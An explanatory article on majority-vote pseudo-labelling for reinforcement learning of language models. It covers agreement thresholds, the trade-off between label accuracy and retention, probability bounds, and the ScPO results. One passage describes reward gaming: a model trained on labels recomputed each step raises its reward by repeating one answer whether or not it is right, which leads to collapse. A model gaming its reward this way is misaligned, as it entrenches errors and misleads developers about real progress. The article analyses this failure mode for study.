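# Majority-vote pseudo-labels in reinforcement learning: how agreement thresholds trade label accuracy against dataset size

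## How agreement between samples becomes a training label

Majority-vote pseudo-labelling trains a language model on questions that have no answer key. The model answers each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. This answer is called a *pseudo-label*, while a reference answer accepted as correct is called a *gold label*. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so many systems discard questions on which too few of the model's answers agree. Requiring more agreement lets in fewer wrong labels but leaves fewer questions to train on. The choice of threshold also bears on whether a model trained on its own majority answers gets better at the task or only becomes more confident in mistakes it already makes.

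### Training with an answer key

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a complete response to a question (a *rollout*), a scoring function gives the response a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. Previously, the score usually came from a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler method, in which a fixed function checks the response and gives a set reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the function compares the response's final answer with the reference answer, using a rule-based program such as Math-Verify (*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, 2025). *How Far Can Unsupervised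 RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of training with much of the progress that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 made in mathematics, coding and science.

The comparison needs a reference answer. For school problems, a textbook can supply one. For harder problems, He and colleagues argue that labelling by hand at scale costs too much, and that reliable answers become hard to get at all once models match or pass the experts in a specialised field. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, consider questions to which no human may know the solution. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a new or specialised domain may have neither labelled data nor a dependable automatic checker. A model can write new questions by the thousand, but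 those also come without reference answers.

### One question, five rollouts

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem in which Henry rides 60 miles, stopping once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The stops are 25 miles apart. When Google's PaLM-540B picked the most probable next word at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. When it sampled words with some randomness instead, it used other methods, and both of the sampled solutions printed in the paper reach 25.

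Suppose a training program samples five rollouts that end in "25", "40", "25 miles", "45" and "25.0". The 45 comes from subtracting 15 from 60 without also subtracting the first 20 miles. The program processes the five answers as follows.

1. It extracts the final answer from each rollout and ignores the reasoning before it. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is"; many later systems have the model put its final answer in a box and read that.
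2. It groups equivalent answers. "25", "25 miles" and "25.0" belong together. A program that compared raw strings would find five different answers here and no agreement whatever.
3. It counts. The answer 25 has three votes, 40 has one and 45 has one.
4. It compares the leading count with the *agreement threshold*, the smallest vote count or vote share at which a question keeps its pseudo-label. With a threshold of three of five, the question stays in the training set with the label 25. With a threshold of four of five, the program discards it.

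The *vote share* is the fraction of rollouts that give the most frequent answer, here 3/5 or 0.6. Some rollouts break off before reaching an answer. Shafayat and colleagues count only rollouts with a readable answer as votes, and drop the question if there are none. If one of Henry's five rollouts had no readable answer and three of the other four agreed, the share would be 60% of the rollouts sampled but 75% of the votes cast, so a threshold on vote share needs a stated denominator.

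An answer with three of five votes has a strict majority, so no other answer can also reach three. An answer with two of five has at best a plurality. If one of the correct rollouts instead added 20 and 15 and ended in 35, the answer 25 would still be right and would still lead, with two votes against one each for three other answers. A three-of-five rule would discard it, but a two-of-five rule would keep it. Under a two-of-five rule, two answers can also both reach the threshold. If the rollouts end in 25, 25, 40, 40 and 45, the program needs a rule for breaking the tie. In the research literature, "majority vote" refers to the most frequent answer, whatever its share. Shafayat and colleagues, for instance, define the majority answer as the most common one, so an answer with six votes could win among the 32 rollouts they sample per question.

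Two more quantities describe a threshold's effect on a whole set of questions. The *retention rate* is the fraction of questions that pass the threshold and stay in the training set. *Label accuracy* is the fraction of retained pseudo-labels that match the gold label. If Henry's question were the entire set, a three-of-five rule would give 100% on both, while a four-of-five rule would retain nothing and leave label accuracy undefined. The invented figures below show the trade-off for a hundred questions, with five rollouts per question and ties broken at random.

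| Threshold | Questions kept | Correct labels among them | Retention rate | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 40 | 38 | 40% | 95% |
| Four of five | 60 | 55 | 60% | 92% |
| Three of five | 78 | 67 | 78% | 86% |
| Two of five | 95 | 74 | 95% | 78% |

Lowering the threshold from three votes to two adds 17 questions, 7 with correct labels and 10 with wrong ones. Whether the larger dataset is worth the extra errors depends on how much a wrong label harms training, which the table doesn't show. Even the strictest rule keeps two wrong labels, because a model can give the same wrong answer five times. In real use, the last column would be missing, because retention rate can be computed by counting but label accuracy requires gold labels. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on datasets whose answer keys they have set aside for this purpose.

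Majority voting requires answers that a program can match. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that exact matching limits the method to closed-ended tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice. For translation and summarising, they replace the vote with a score for how close each response is in meaning to the others, because two good translations of a sentence are rarely identical.

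### From label to update

The *majority reward* is 1 for a rollout that matches the pseudo-label, the question's most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025), a method for training a model on unlabelled test questions, uses this reward. Henry's five rollouts earn 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, the same rewards an answer key would have given. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the majority reward and the gold reward are the same on every question where the most frequent answer is correct, so only the questions where it is wrong make the two kinds of training differ.

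Many of these systems turn rewards into updates with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw reward doesn't show whether a response did better than expected on that question. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for one question, scores them and uses their average reward as the estimate. The update makes rollouts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Implementations usually also limit how far the model can move in one step or drift from its starting point; the exact formula comes later, with SCRL. On Henry's question the average reward is 0.6, so the update makes the three rollouts that ended in 25 more likely and the other two less likely.

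GRPO scores each response only against the other responses to the same question, so developers often sample many more responses per question than they would with other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 per question. This suits majority voting because the responses sampled for training can also be used as votes, and Shafayat and colleagues count no extra computation for labelling.

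If the wrong answer, 40, had won by three votes to two, the update would have strengthened the three mistaken rollouts and weakened the two correct ones, by the same amounts as before. If all five rollouts agree and the same five receive the rewards, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question at that step, even though the question passes the strictest possible threshold.

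### Labels made once and labels made during training

A developer can run the vote once, before training starts. The starting model answers every question, a program applies the threshold, and the labels that pass become a fixed answer key, including any wrong ones. A developer can also run the vote at every training step. The current model answers a batch of questions, its most frequent answer to each question becomes the label, and the updated model then labels the next batch. TTRL and Self-Rewarded Training, the method of Shafayat and colleagues, work this way. An intermediate option is to relabel in rounds. *Improving Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension with Self-Training* (Huang, Huang and Lee, 2021) trained a question-answering model on a whole set of pseudo-labels, had it label the set again, and repeated this several times.

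A training run can sample fresh rollouts from the current model without also using that model to produce fresh labels. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct responses sampled from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct responses sampled from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, but the second later pulled clearly ahead. Correctness was judged against known answers, so the result favours fresh rollouts but doesn't test fresh labels. Shafayat and colleagues tested labels more directly. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on the training questions before reinforcement learning, then trained it against those stored labels. Accuracy was comparable to that of the version that voted anew at each step, and training was markedly more stable.

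A plausible reason is that a label recomputed at each step changes with the model. The model can then raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. This can lead to *collapse*, the stage of training at which agreement keeps rising while accuracy falls. With a stored label, the model earns no reward for settling on a new wrong answer. However, stored labels never improve. If the starting model gave Henry's question the wrong label, 40, and the model later learns to solve it, the stored label will still penalise the right answer.

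An agreement threshold that is applied once keeps a fixed share of the questions. When the same threshold is applied at every training step, it keeps more questions as the model's samples agree more often, so a threshold that was strict at the start may exclude very few questions by the end.

### Where the method comes from

The threshold and the vote were both in use before they were combined. The threshold comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, trace the idea of training a model on its own predictions back to 1965. Their image classifier keeps a pseudo-label only if the model gives its preferred class a probability of at least 0.95. They tested thresholds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using labels for only 250 images. Raising the threshold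 from 0.25 to 0.95 cut the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 6.4% to 3.5% and the error on test images from 6.4% to 4.8%. At 0.99, only 2.1% of pseudo-labels were wrong, but test error was 5.1%, a difference too small to mean much on a single split of the data. They concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity, but the experiment barely tested quantity, since even the strictest threshold kept 92% of the images. The danger of training on wrong pseudo-labels was already well known. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct, which is called confirmation bias. One of their remedies was to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every training batch, which is impossible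 when a model trains on majority votes alone.

Majority voting was first used to answer questions, with no training involved. Wang and colleagues introduced it as *self-consistency*, which samples several rollouts for one question and takes the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and they reported that five or ten samples usually bring most of the gain. They also found that vote share tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, whereas the probabilities the model assigned to its own responses barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. That made vote share a natural replacement for class probability, the measure of confidence used with image classifiers. Their paper already suggested using self-consistency to make training data, and Jiang and colleagues trace how others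 did so, first to filter examples for fine-tuning, then to build pairs of better and worse answers, and then, with TTRL, as a reward. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting works because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while faulty reasoning leads to different ones. Wrong answers that differ from rollout to rollout are *scattered errors*, and they rarely win a vote. A *concentrated error*, one wrong answer that the model gives to a question more often than the right one, usually does win, and drawing more samples makes that more likely.

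## What two, three, four or five matching answers out of five imply

How often the model gives each answer determines both a threshold's retention rate and its label accuracy. Suppose a model gives each possible answer to a question with a fixed probability, and its rollouts are independent. Sampling five rollouts is then like rolling a weighted die five times, with one face per answer.

Rollouts only have to be independent once the question is fixed. They share the question's pitfalls, but the probabilities already account for that, since a misleading question is one where some wrong answer has a high probability. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this independence using records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answering each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions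 by hardly more than chance would produce (they put the correlation at about 0.0007).

### Counting votes

If an answer has probability p, its chance of getting exactly k of five votes is binomial: C(5,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(5−k). C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose which k rollouts give that answer, which is 10 for two or three votes, 5 for four and 1 for five. Only one answer can get three or more votes, so this formula is enough for those thresholds.

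An answer with two votes leads only if the other three rollouts all disagree with one another, so the calculation needs the probabilities of the other answers too. The multinomial formula covers this case. If the answers receive n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on votes, the chance of that result is 5!/(n₁! n₂! n₃! …) × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × p₃^n₃ …

Five votes can split in seven ways. Splits of 5, 4-1, 3-2 and 3-1-1 contain a strict majority. In a 2-1-1-1 split, one answer leads with two votes. A 2-2-1 split is a tie, and in a 1-1-1-1-1 split no two answers match. The two examples below discard ties, so "two of five" means a 2-1-1-1 split or any strict majority.

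Other papers keep ties. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the right answer a chance w of winning when it ties for the lead. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) picks the lowest-numbered of the tied answers. With 50 samples per question, the lead was tied in 7.5% of cases on AIME, a maths contest with whole-number answers up to 999, and in 0.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. This rule favours small numbers on AIME, but breaking ties at random barely changed the paper's results. Ties matter more with five rollouts, as the first example shows.

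### Example A: scattered errors

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and each of eight wrong answers with probability 0.1. The right answer is then its most probable answer, even though the model is wrong 80% of the time.

1. The right answer gets three or more votes. The chances are 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512 for three, 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064 for four and 0.2⁵ = 0.0003 for five, or 0.0579 together.
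2. A wrong answer gets three or more votes. For one particular wrong answer, the chances are 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045 and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. They add up to 0.00856, and there are eight such answers, which gives 0.0685.
3. The right answer leads with exactly two votes. The other three rollouts must give three different wrong answers, which has a chance of 8 × 7 × 6 × 0.1³ = 0.336. The total is 10 × 0.2² × 0.336 = 0.1344.
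4. A wrong answer leads with exactly two votes. The other three rollouts must differ from it and from each other. If none of them is right, the chance is 7 × 6 × 5 × 0.1³ = 0.210. If one of them is right, it is 3 × 0.2 × 7 × 6 × 0.1² = 0.252. One wrong answer therefore leads with a chance of 10 × 0.1² × 0.462 = 0.0462, and all eight together with 0.3696.

A three-of-five rule keeps the cases in parts 1 and 2. A two-of-five rule adds those in parts 3 and 4.

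| Threshold | Kept with right label | Kept with wrong label | Retention rate | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 19.2% | 43.8% | 63.0% | 31% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 6.8% | 12.6% | 46% |
| Four of five | 0.67% | 0.37% | 1.0% | 65% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 80% |

Of the 37% of questions that fail even the two-of-five rule, about 13 percentage points are ties and the rest are five different answers.

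Accuracy rises with the threshold because the right answer is twice as probable as any particular wrong one, so each additional matching vote doubles the odds in its favour. After five matching votes, the odds are 32 to 1 over any particular wrong answer. There are eight possible wrong answers, so the overall odds are 32 to 8, or 80% accuracy. Only four questions in 10,000 meet this threshold. The two-of-five rule keeps far more questions, and 31% of its labels are correct, compared with 20% for a single rollout.

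The example is extreme, but the right answer is often the most common one without being a majority. In the records Bay and Yearick analysed, the most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, but the right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20%.

### Example B: a mixed set

Training sets mix questions of different kinds. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8. Another 30% are hard, and that probability is 0.4. In both groups no two wrong answers match, so the right answer leads whenever it gets at least two votes. On the remaining 20%, the right answer has probability 0.2, one wrong answer has probability 0.6, and the other wrong answers never match each other.

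The binomial formula is enough for the easy and hard questions. On a hard question, for instance, the right answer gets exactly two votes with probability 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.3456. Hard questions are 30% of the set, so those with exactly two correct votes make up 10.4% of it.

On a question with a concentrated error, the favoured wrong answer leads with two votes if the right answer has at most one. The chance that the wrong answer gets two votes and the right answer none is 10 × 0.6² × 0.2³ = 0.0288. The chance that they get two and one is 30 × 0.6² × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0864, which brings the total to 0.1152. By the same calculation, the right answer has a 0.0320 chance of leading with two votes. If both have two votes, they tie and the question is dropped.

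The next table sorts the questions by how many votes the leading answer received. The middle columns are percentages of the whole set.

| Votes for the leader | Easy, label right | Hard, label right | Concentrated error, label right | Concentrated error, label wrong | Label accuracy in this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.6 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 85% |
| Three | 10.2 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 72% |
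| Four | 20.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 82% |
| Five | 16.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 91% |

A threshold keeps its own row and every row below it, with these results:

| Threshold | Retention rate | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 87% | 82% |
| Three of five | 71% | 81% |
| Four of five | 46% | 85% |
| Five of five | 18% | 91% |

Label accuracy dips when the threshold rises from two to three, because the discarded questions, those in the top row, have labels that are 85% right, while the labels that remain are 81% right. About two thirds of the discarded questions are hard ones with scattered errors. Only the right answer can win the vote on those questions, so even a weak plurality is reliable. Concentrated errors usually collect three or more votes and stay in the dataset, so the stricter rule removes a fifth of the correct labels but only a seventh of the wrong ones.

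Strict thresholds also change which questions the model trains on. Hard questions make up 30% of the original set, 23% of the questions a two-of-five rule keeps, and under 2% of those unanimity keeps. The size of the dip comes from the invented mixture, and finding out whether a real dataset has one requires measured sweeps, such as those for self-consistency preference optimization.

The accuracy of a single rollout can't predict how accurate the labels will be. Suppose a rollout is right 20% of the time on each of three questions. On the first, wrong answers never coincide, so every label that passes the two-of-five rule is right. On the second, wrong answers follow Example A, and 31% of the labels are right. On the third, they are concentrated as in Example B, and 10% are right. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) make the general point in *Which Answers Agree?* that marking each response right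 or wrong doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be, because that also depends on which responses agree.

### Wrong favourites and unlucky samples

A majority label can be wrong for two reasons. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, or it may be right and lose the vote by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an exact formula for questions with only two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the vote picks something other than the most probable answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

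(1 − B) × V + B × (1 − V).

If the most probable answer is right, the label is wrong with probability V, which shrinks with more rollouts. If the most probable answer is wrong, the probability of a wrong label is 1 − V. This approaches 1 with more rollouts, because the correct answer can win the vote only by chance and a larger sample makes that less likely.

V shrinks exponentially. If m is the number of rollouts and p the chance that one rollout is right, then

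V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. When p is above one half, the vote is wrong only if the fraction of correct rollouts is one half or lower, which is at least p − ½ below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of correct answers among m independent rollouts falls t or more below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and setting t to p − ½ gives the bound. When p is below one half, the same argument applies to the wrong answer.

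The table compares five rollouts with 32, for two-answer questions and with ties broken at random.

| Chance that a rollout is right | Wrong label with 5 rollouts | Wrong label with 32 rollouts | Bound on V with 5 | Bound on V with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.8% | 0.009% | 41% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 13% | 90% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 87% | 90% | 53% |

The bound is loose, but it gives the right direction of change. Going from 5 to 32 rollouts removes most of the error at 0.6 and nearly all of it at 0.8, but at 0.4 it makes the label more likely to be wrong. As rollouts increase, the overall error rate in a set that mixes such questions approaches the fraction of questions whose most probable answer is wrong. The paper compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts in training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, on the AMC contest. With more rollouts, the pseudo-labels fluctuated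 less and the model's accuracy rose more steadily.

This result dates to 1785, when Condorcet showed that the chance that a majority of independent voters is right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this is too optimistic for real juries. Votes are independent only given what the voters share, such as the evidence, and the evidence is sometimes misleading. When it is, each voter is more likely wrong than right, and so is a large majority. Repeated rollouts of one model share even more than jurors do.

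### More than two possible answers

The formula above assumes only two possible answers. For Example A, where a rollout is right with probability 0.2, it implies that the majority answer is probably wrong, although the right answer is the most probable one. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes the two-answer case as the worst case, because all the wrong answers are identical and the right one needs more than half of the votes. If the wrong answers all differ, 20% of the votes can be enough.

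With more than two possible answers, the bound depends on the margin Δ, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If the margin is positive, *Label-free steering* (2026) bounds the chance of a wrong label by (K − 1) × exp(−mΔ²/2), where K is the number of possible answers and m is the number of rollouts. With two answers, Δ equals 2p − 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier bound. In Example A, the margin is 0.1 and K is 9, so the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until m reaches 416. The bound falls below 5% at 1,016 rollouts.

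Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, tighten this bound by replacing Δ²/2 with −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²), where p₁ is the probability of the right answer and p₂ that of the strongest wrong one. This reduces the number of rollouts needed from 1,016 to 294, still far more than 5 or 32. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ², so halving the margin requires about four times as many rollouts.

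Li and Long also prove that when a wrong answer is the most probable, the chance of the majority vote selecting the right one falls exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. In Example B, where the errors are concentrated, the right answer leads 9% of the time with five rollouts and at most 2.7% with 32.

With more rollouts, vote shares settle near the underlying probabilities. With very many, the leading share in Example B would be close to 0.8 on easy questions, 0.4 on hard ones and 0.6 on those with a concentrated error. A threshold below 0.4 would keep every question, with 80% of labels right. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 would discard all the hard questions but keep all the concentrated errors, so accuracy would fall to 71%. A threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would keep only the easy questions, all labelled correctly. The dip at three of five reflects the same pattern, made less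 sharp by the small number of votes. More sampling would therefore make a well-placed threshold much better and a badly placed one worse, and a developer without gold labels can't tell whether a threshold is well placed.

The same vote share also implies different accuracy at different sample sizes. Three votes of five and 18 of 30 are both 60%. Suppose there are two answers, equally plausible beforehand, and each rollout is right with probability 0.6. List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* re-examines a formula of Condorcet's in which the chance that the majority is right depends only on this probability and the difference between the two vote counts. The odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4) raised to that difference. Three of five is a lead of one vote, which gives a 60% chance, while 18 of 30 is a lead of six, which gives 92%. A percentage threshold copied from a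 system with 32 rollouts to one with five therefore filters differently.

### Confident errors and confident truths

List's formula requires a known competence above one half. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat competence as unknown and find that the number of votes then matters as well as the majority's lead. If competence may also be below one half, and such values are just as plausible beforehand as those above it, the two possibilities cancel and even a unanimous vote leaves the odds at one to one. Agreement among a model's answers is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that we already believe the model is usually right on questions of that kind.

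This problem doesn't show in Example B because the concentrated errors there have a probability of 0.6 and the easy answers 0.8, so a threshold can partly separate them. Suppose instead that on the last 20% of questions the model never gives the right answer, gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, and otherwise gives scattered wrong answers. These questions then produce the same distribution of vote counts as the easy ones, so any rule based on counts must keep or discard both kinds at the same rate. Thresholds of two, three, four and five give label accuracies of 78, 75, 73 and 72%. Accuracy falls because each higher threshold discards correct labels on hard questions without changing the ratio of confident errors to confident correct answers. More rollouts wouldn't help either. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* treats vote share as a sign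 of whether a label would stay the same under resampling, and holds that detecting a wrong majority answer generally takes outside information.

The most common answer is often wrong on difficult questions. Li and Long sampled nine rollouts per problem on MATH-500 and found that the most common answer was wrong on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared among the nine but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems.

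Samples can agree closely on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1 agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the agreed answer was wrong. When the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had to reason step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Some of this agreement was on an option's letter more than its content, since shuffling the options changed many majority answers, and a few of the questions may have a wrong answer key. Still, agreement was positively correlated with correctness for every model and prompt that Ding tested, on both GPQA and AIME. So an agreement threshold usually gives some information about whether a label is correct, though far less than an 80% vote share suggests.

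For weaker models, agreement can carry almost no information about whether an answer is right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question on the same benchmark. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama did worse on these questions than on its low-agreement ones. Its single-sample accuracy was 27%, barely above guessing among four options, so it had little knowledge for agreement to reflect. Bahuguna also found that, compared with one sample, voting over 64 lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both, because the questions that gained tended to gain a lot.

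Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement fails as a signal, but Zhang and colleagues offer a partial answer. For each question, they used separate runs to estimate the model's preference for each answer, simulated independent votes from those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement on wrong answers with the real agreement. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Ding's participants had written their own prompts, and allowing preferences to vary between runs more than accounted for the rest. A stable preference for one wrong answer, as in Example B, is therefore enough to produce most confident errors, although the simulation doesn't show where that preference comes from.

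Different models can share such preferences. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice the rate expected from how often each model picks each letter. The sample is small, but the result suggests that adding votes from another company's model would still leave some errors where the votes concentrate on the same wrong answer.

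## Self-consistency preference optimization: label accuracy and data lost at each threshold

Researchers trained models on majority answers before anyone used those answers as a reward. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 rollouts per question from PaLM-540B. They fine-tuned the model to imitate every rollout that reached the most frequent answer and discarded the rest. They set no agreement threshold, so every question stayed in the training set, whether or not its label was right.

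Questions with high agreement still had more weight in training because they supplied more examples. Each rollout with the majority answer entered the training set in four formats, so a question with 30 matching answers produced 120 examples and one with 8 produced 32. Accuracy rose with vote share on GSM8K's training questions, as Wang and colleagues had found before. Huang and colleagues relied on this to limit noise.

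After training, a single rollout was right on 73.5% of GSM8K test questions, up from 56.5% and close to the 74.4% the untrained model reached by voting. Voting with the trained model reached 82.1%. Voting accuracy rose on all six training benchmarks, by 1.1 to 7.7 percentage points. UL2, a weaker public model, gained much less. Its voting accuracy rose from 6.4% to 7.9% on GSM8K and fell from 54.9% to 54.7% on ARC, a set of science questions. The paper attributes the difference to model size. UL2 also had few correct majorities to learn from on GSM8K, where its vote was wrong on more than nine in ten problems before training.

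### Pairs of winning and losing answers

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also used the losing answers. Their method, ScPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. They sampled eight responses per question from Meta's Llama-3 8B. A response with the most frequent answer became the preferred one, and a response with the least frequent answer became the rejected one. They dropped a question if its most frequent answer had too few votes. The model also wrote new problems based on the existing ones, and the same threshold removed many that had no clear answer.

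Each pair gets a weight w, the difference between its two answers' vote counts divided by the number of rollouts. The five rollouts on the Henry problem gave three votes to 25 and one each to 40 and 45, so the weight would be (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. If 40 had beaten 25 by three votes to two, the weight would be 0.2, and the mistaken pair would count half as much. Under GRPO, the mistaken vote changed the model as much as the correct one.

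The weight leaves out the answers ranked between the most common and the least common. Votes of 4, 3 and 1 give the same weight of 3/8 as votes of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, although the close runner-up in the first case makes the leading answer far less certain. SCRL, a later method from *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), compares the leading answer with the runner-up instead.

Training minimises this loss for each pair:

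L = −w × log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − (α × w / |y⁺|) × log M(y⁺)

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and |y⁺| is the length of y⁺ in tokens. M(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and r(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of M(y) to the probability the model gave y at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants β and α were 0.5 and 1.

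The first part of the loss is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss multiplied by the pair's weight. It shrinks as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so it can shrink even while both responses become less likely. The second part counteracts this by raising the probability of the preferred response. A tied pair has a weight of 0, so it has no effect.

Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds and generated new rollouts and labels for the second. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems.

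| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of eight | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| ScPO, round one | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| ScPO, round two | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| Gold labels, round two | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |

ScPO brought single-answer accuracy within a percentage point of training on gold labels. Single-answer accuracy also exceeded the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy, so the model didn't just learn to repeat its original majority answers. But in the second round, single-answer accuracy kept rising while majority-vote accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that much of the later gain came from the model giving its most common answer more often. A third round added less than half a point to single-answer accuracy on either benchmark.

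Huang and colleagues' method, which uses imitation alone, did less well on the same model, reaching 56.7% on GSM8K and 17.0% on MATH after two rounds. Setting every weight to 1 lowered single-answer accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points, although it raised the accuracy of the second-round vote on MATH by a point.

### Four thresholds on MATH

"Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" tests the threshold's effect by training the model for one round on MATH at four settings, each a fraction of the eight votes. It measures data quality as the accuracy of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. Label accuracy can't be lower than this gap, but it can be higher. If the two responses in a pair always give different answers, at most one is right, so label accuracy can't exceed the midpoint between the gap and 100%.

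| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Training pairs | Accuracy gap | Implied label accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | – | 14.46% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6,700 | 18 points | 18–59% | 15.44% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 44–72% | 16.34% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,800 | 57 points | 57–79% | 17.36% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 700 | 68 points | 68–84% | 14.76% |

A threshold of four votes out of eight produced the best model. A threshold of six produced the most accurate labels, but training on them barely improved the model. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the 700 pairs that met this threshold are too few and too similar to train a model of this size.

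True label accuracy is probably near the lower limits. At the loosest setting every question passes, and the untrained model's vote was right on 18.2% of test problems, almost exactly the lower limit of 18%. If the lower limits are accurate, the loosest set held about 1,200 correct labels and 5,500 wrong ones. The four-of-eight set held about 1,000 correct and 800 wrong, so it had lost few correct labels and most of the wrong ones. The six-of-eight set held about 480 correct and 220 wrong. Raising the threshold from four to six therefore removed about 550 each of correct and wrong labels, which is a poor trade-off when correct labels are scarce.

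These counts are rough, partly because the sets may differ in more than strictness. The main experiment had the same 1,800 pairs and the same test accuracy, and 1,200 of its pairs came from problems the model had written. Those problems have no gold answers, so the accuracy gap can apply only to the rest. But the loosest set is exactly as large as the original training set.

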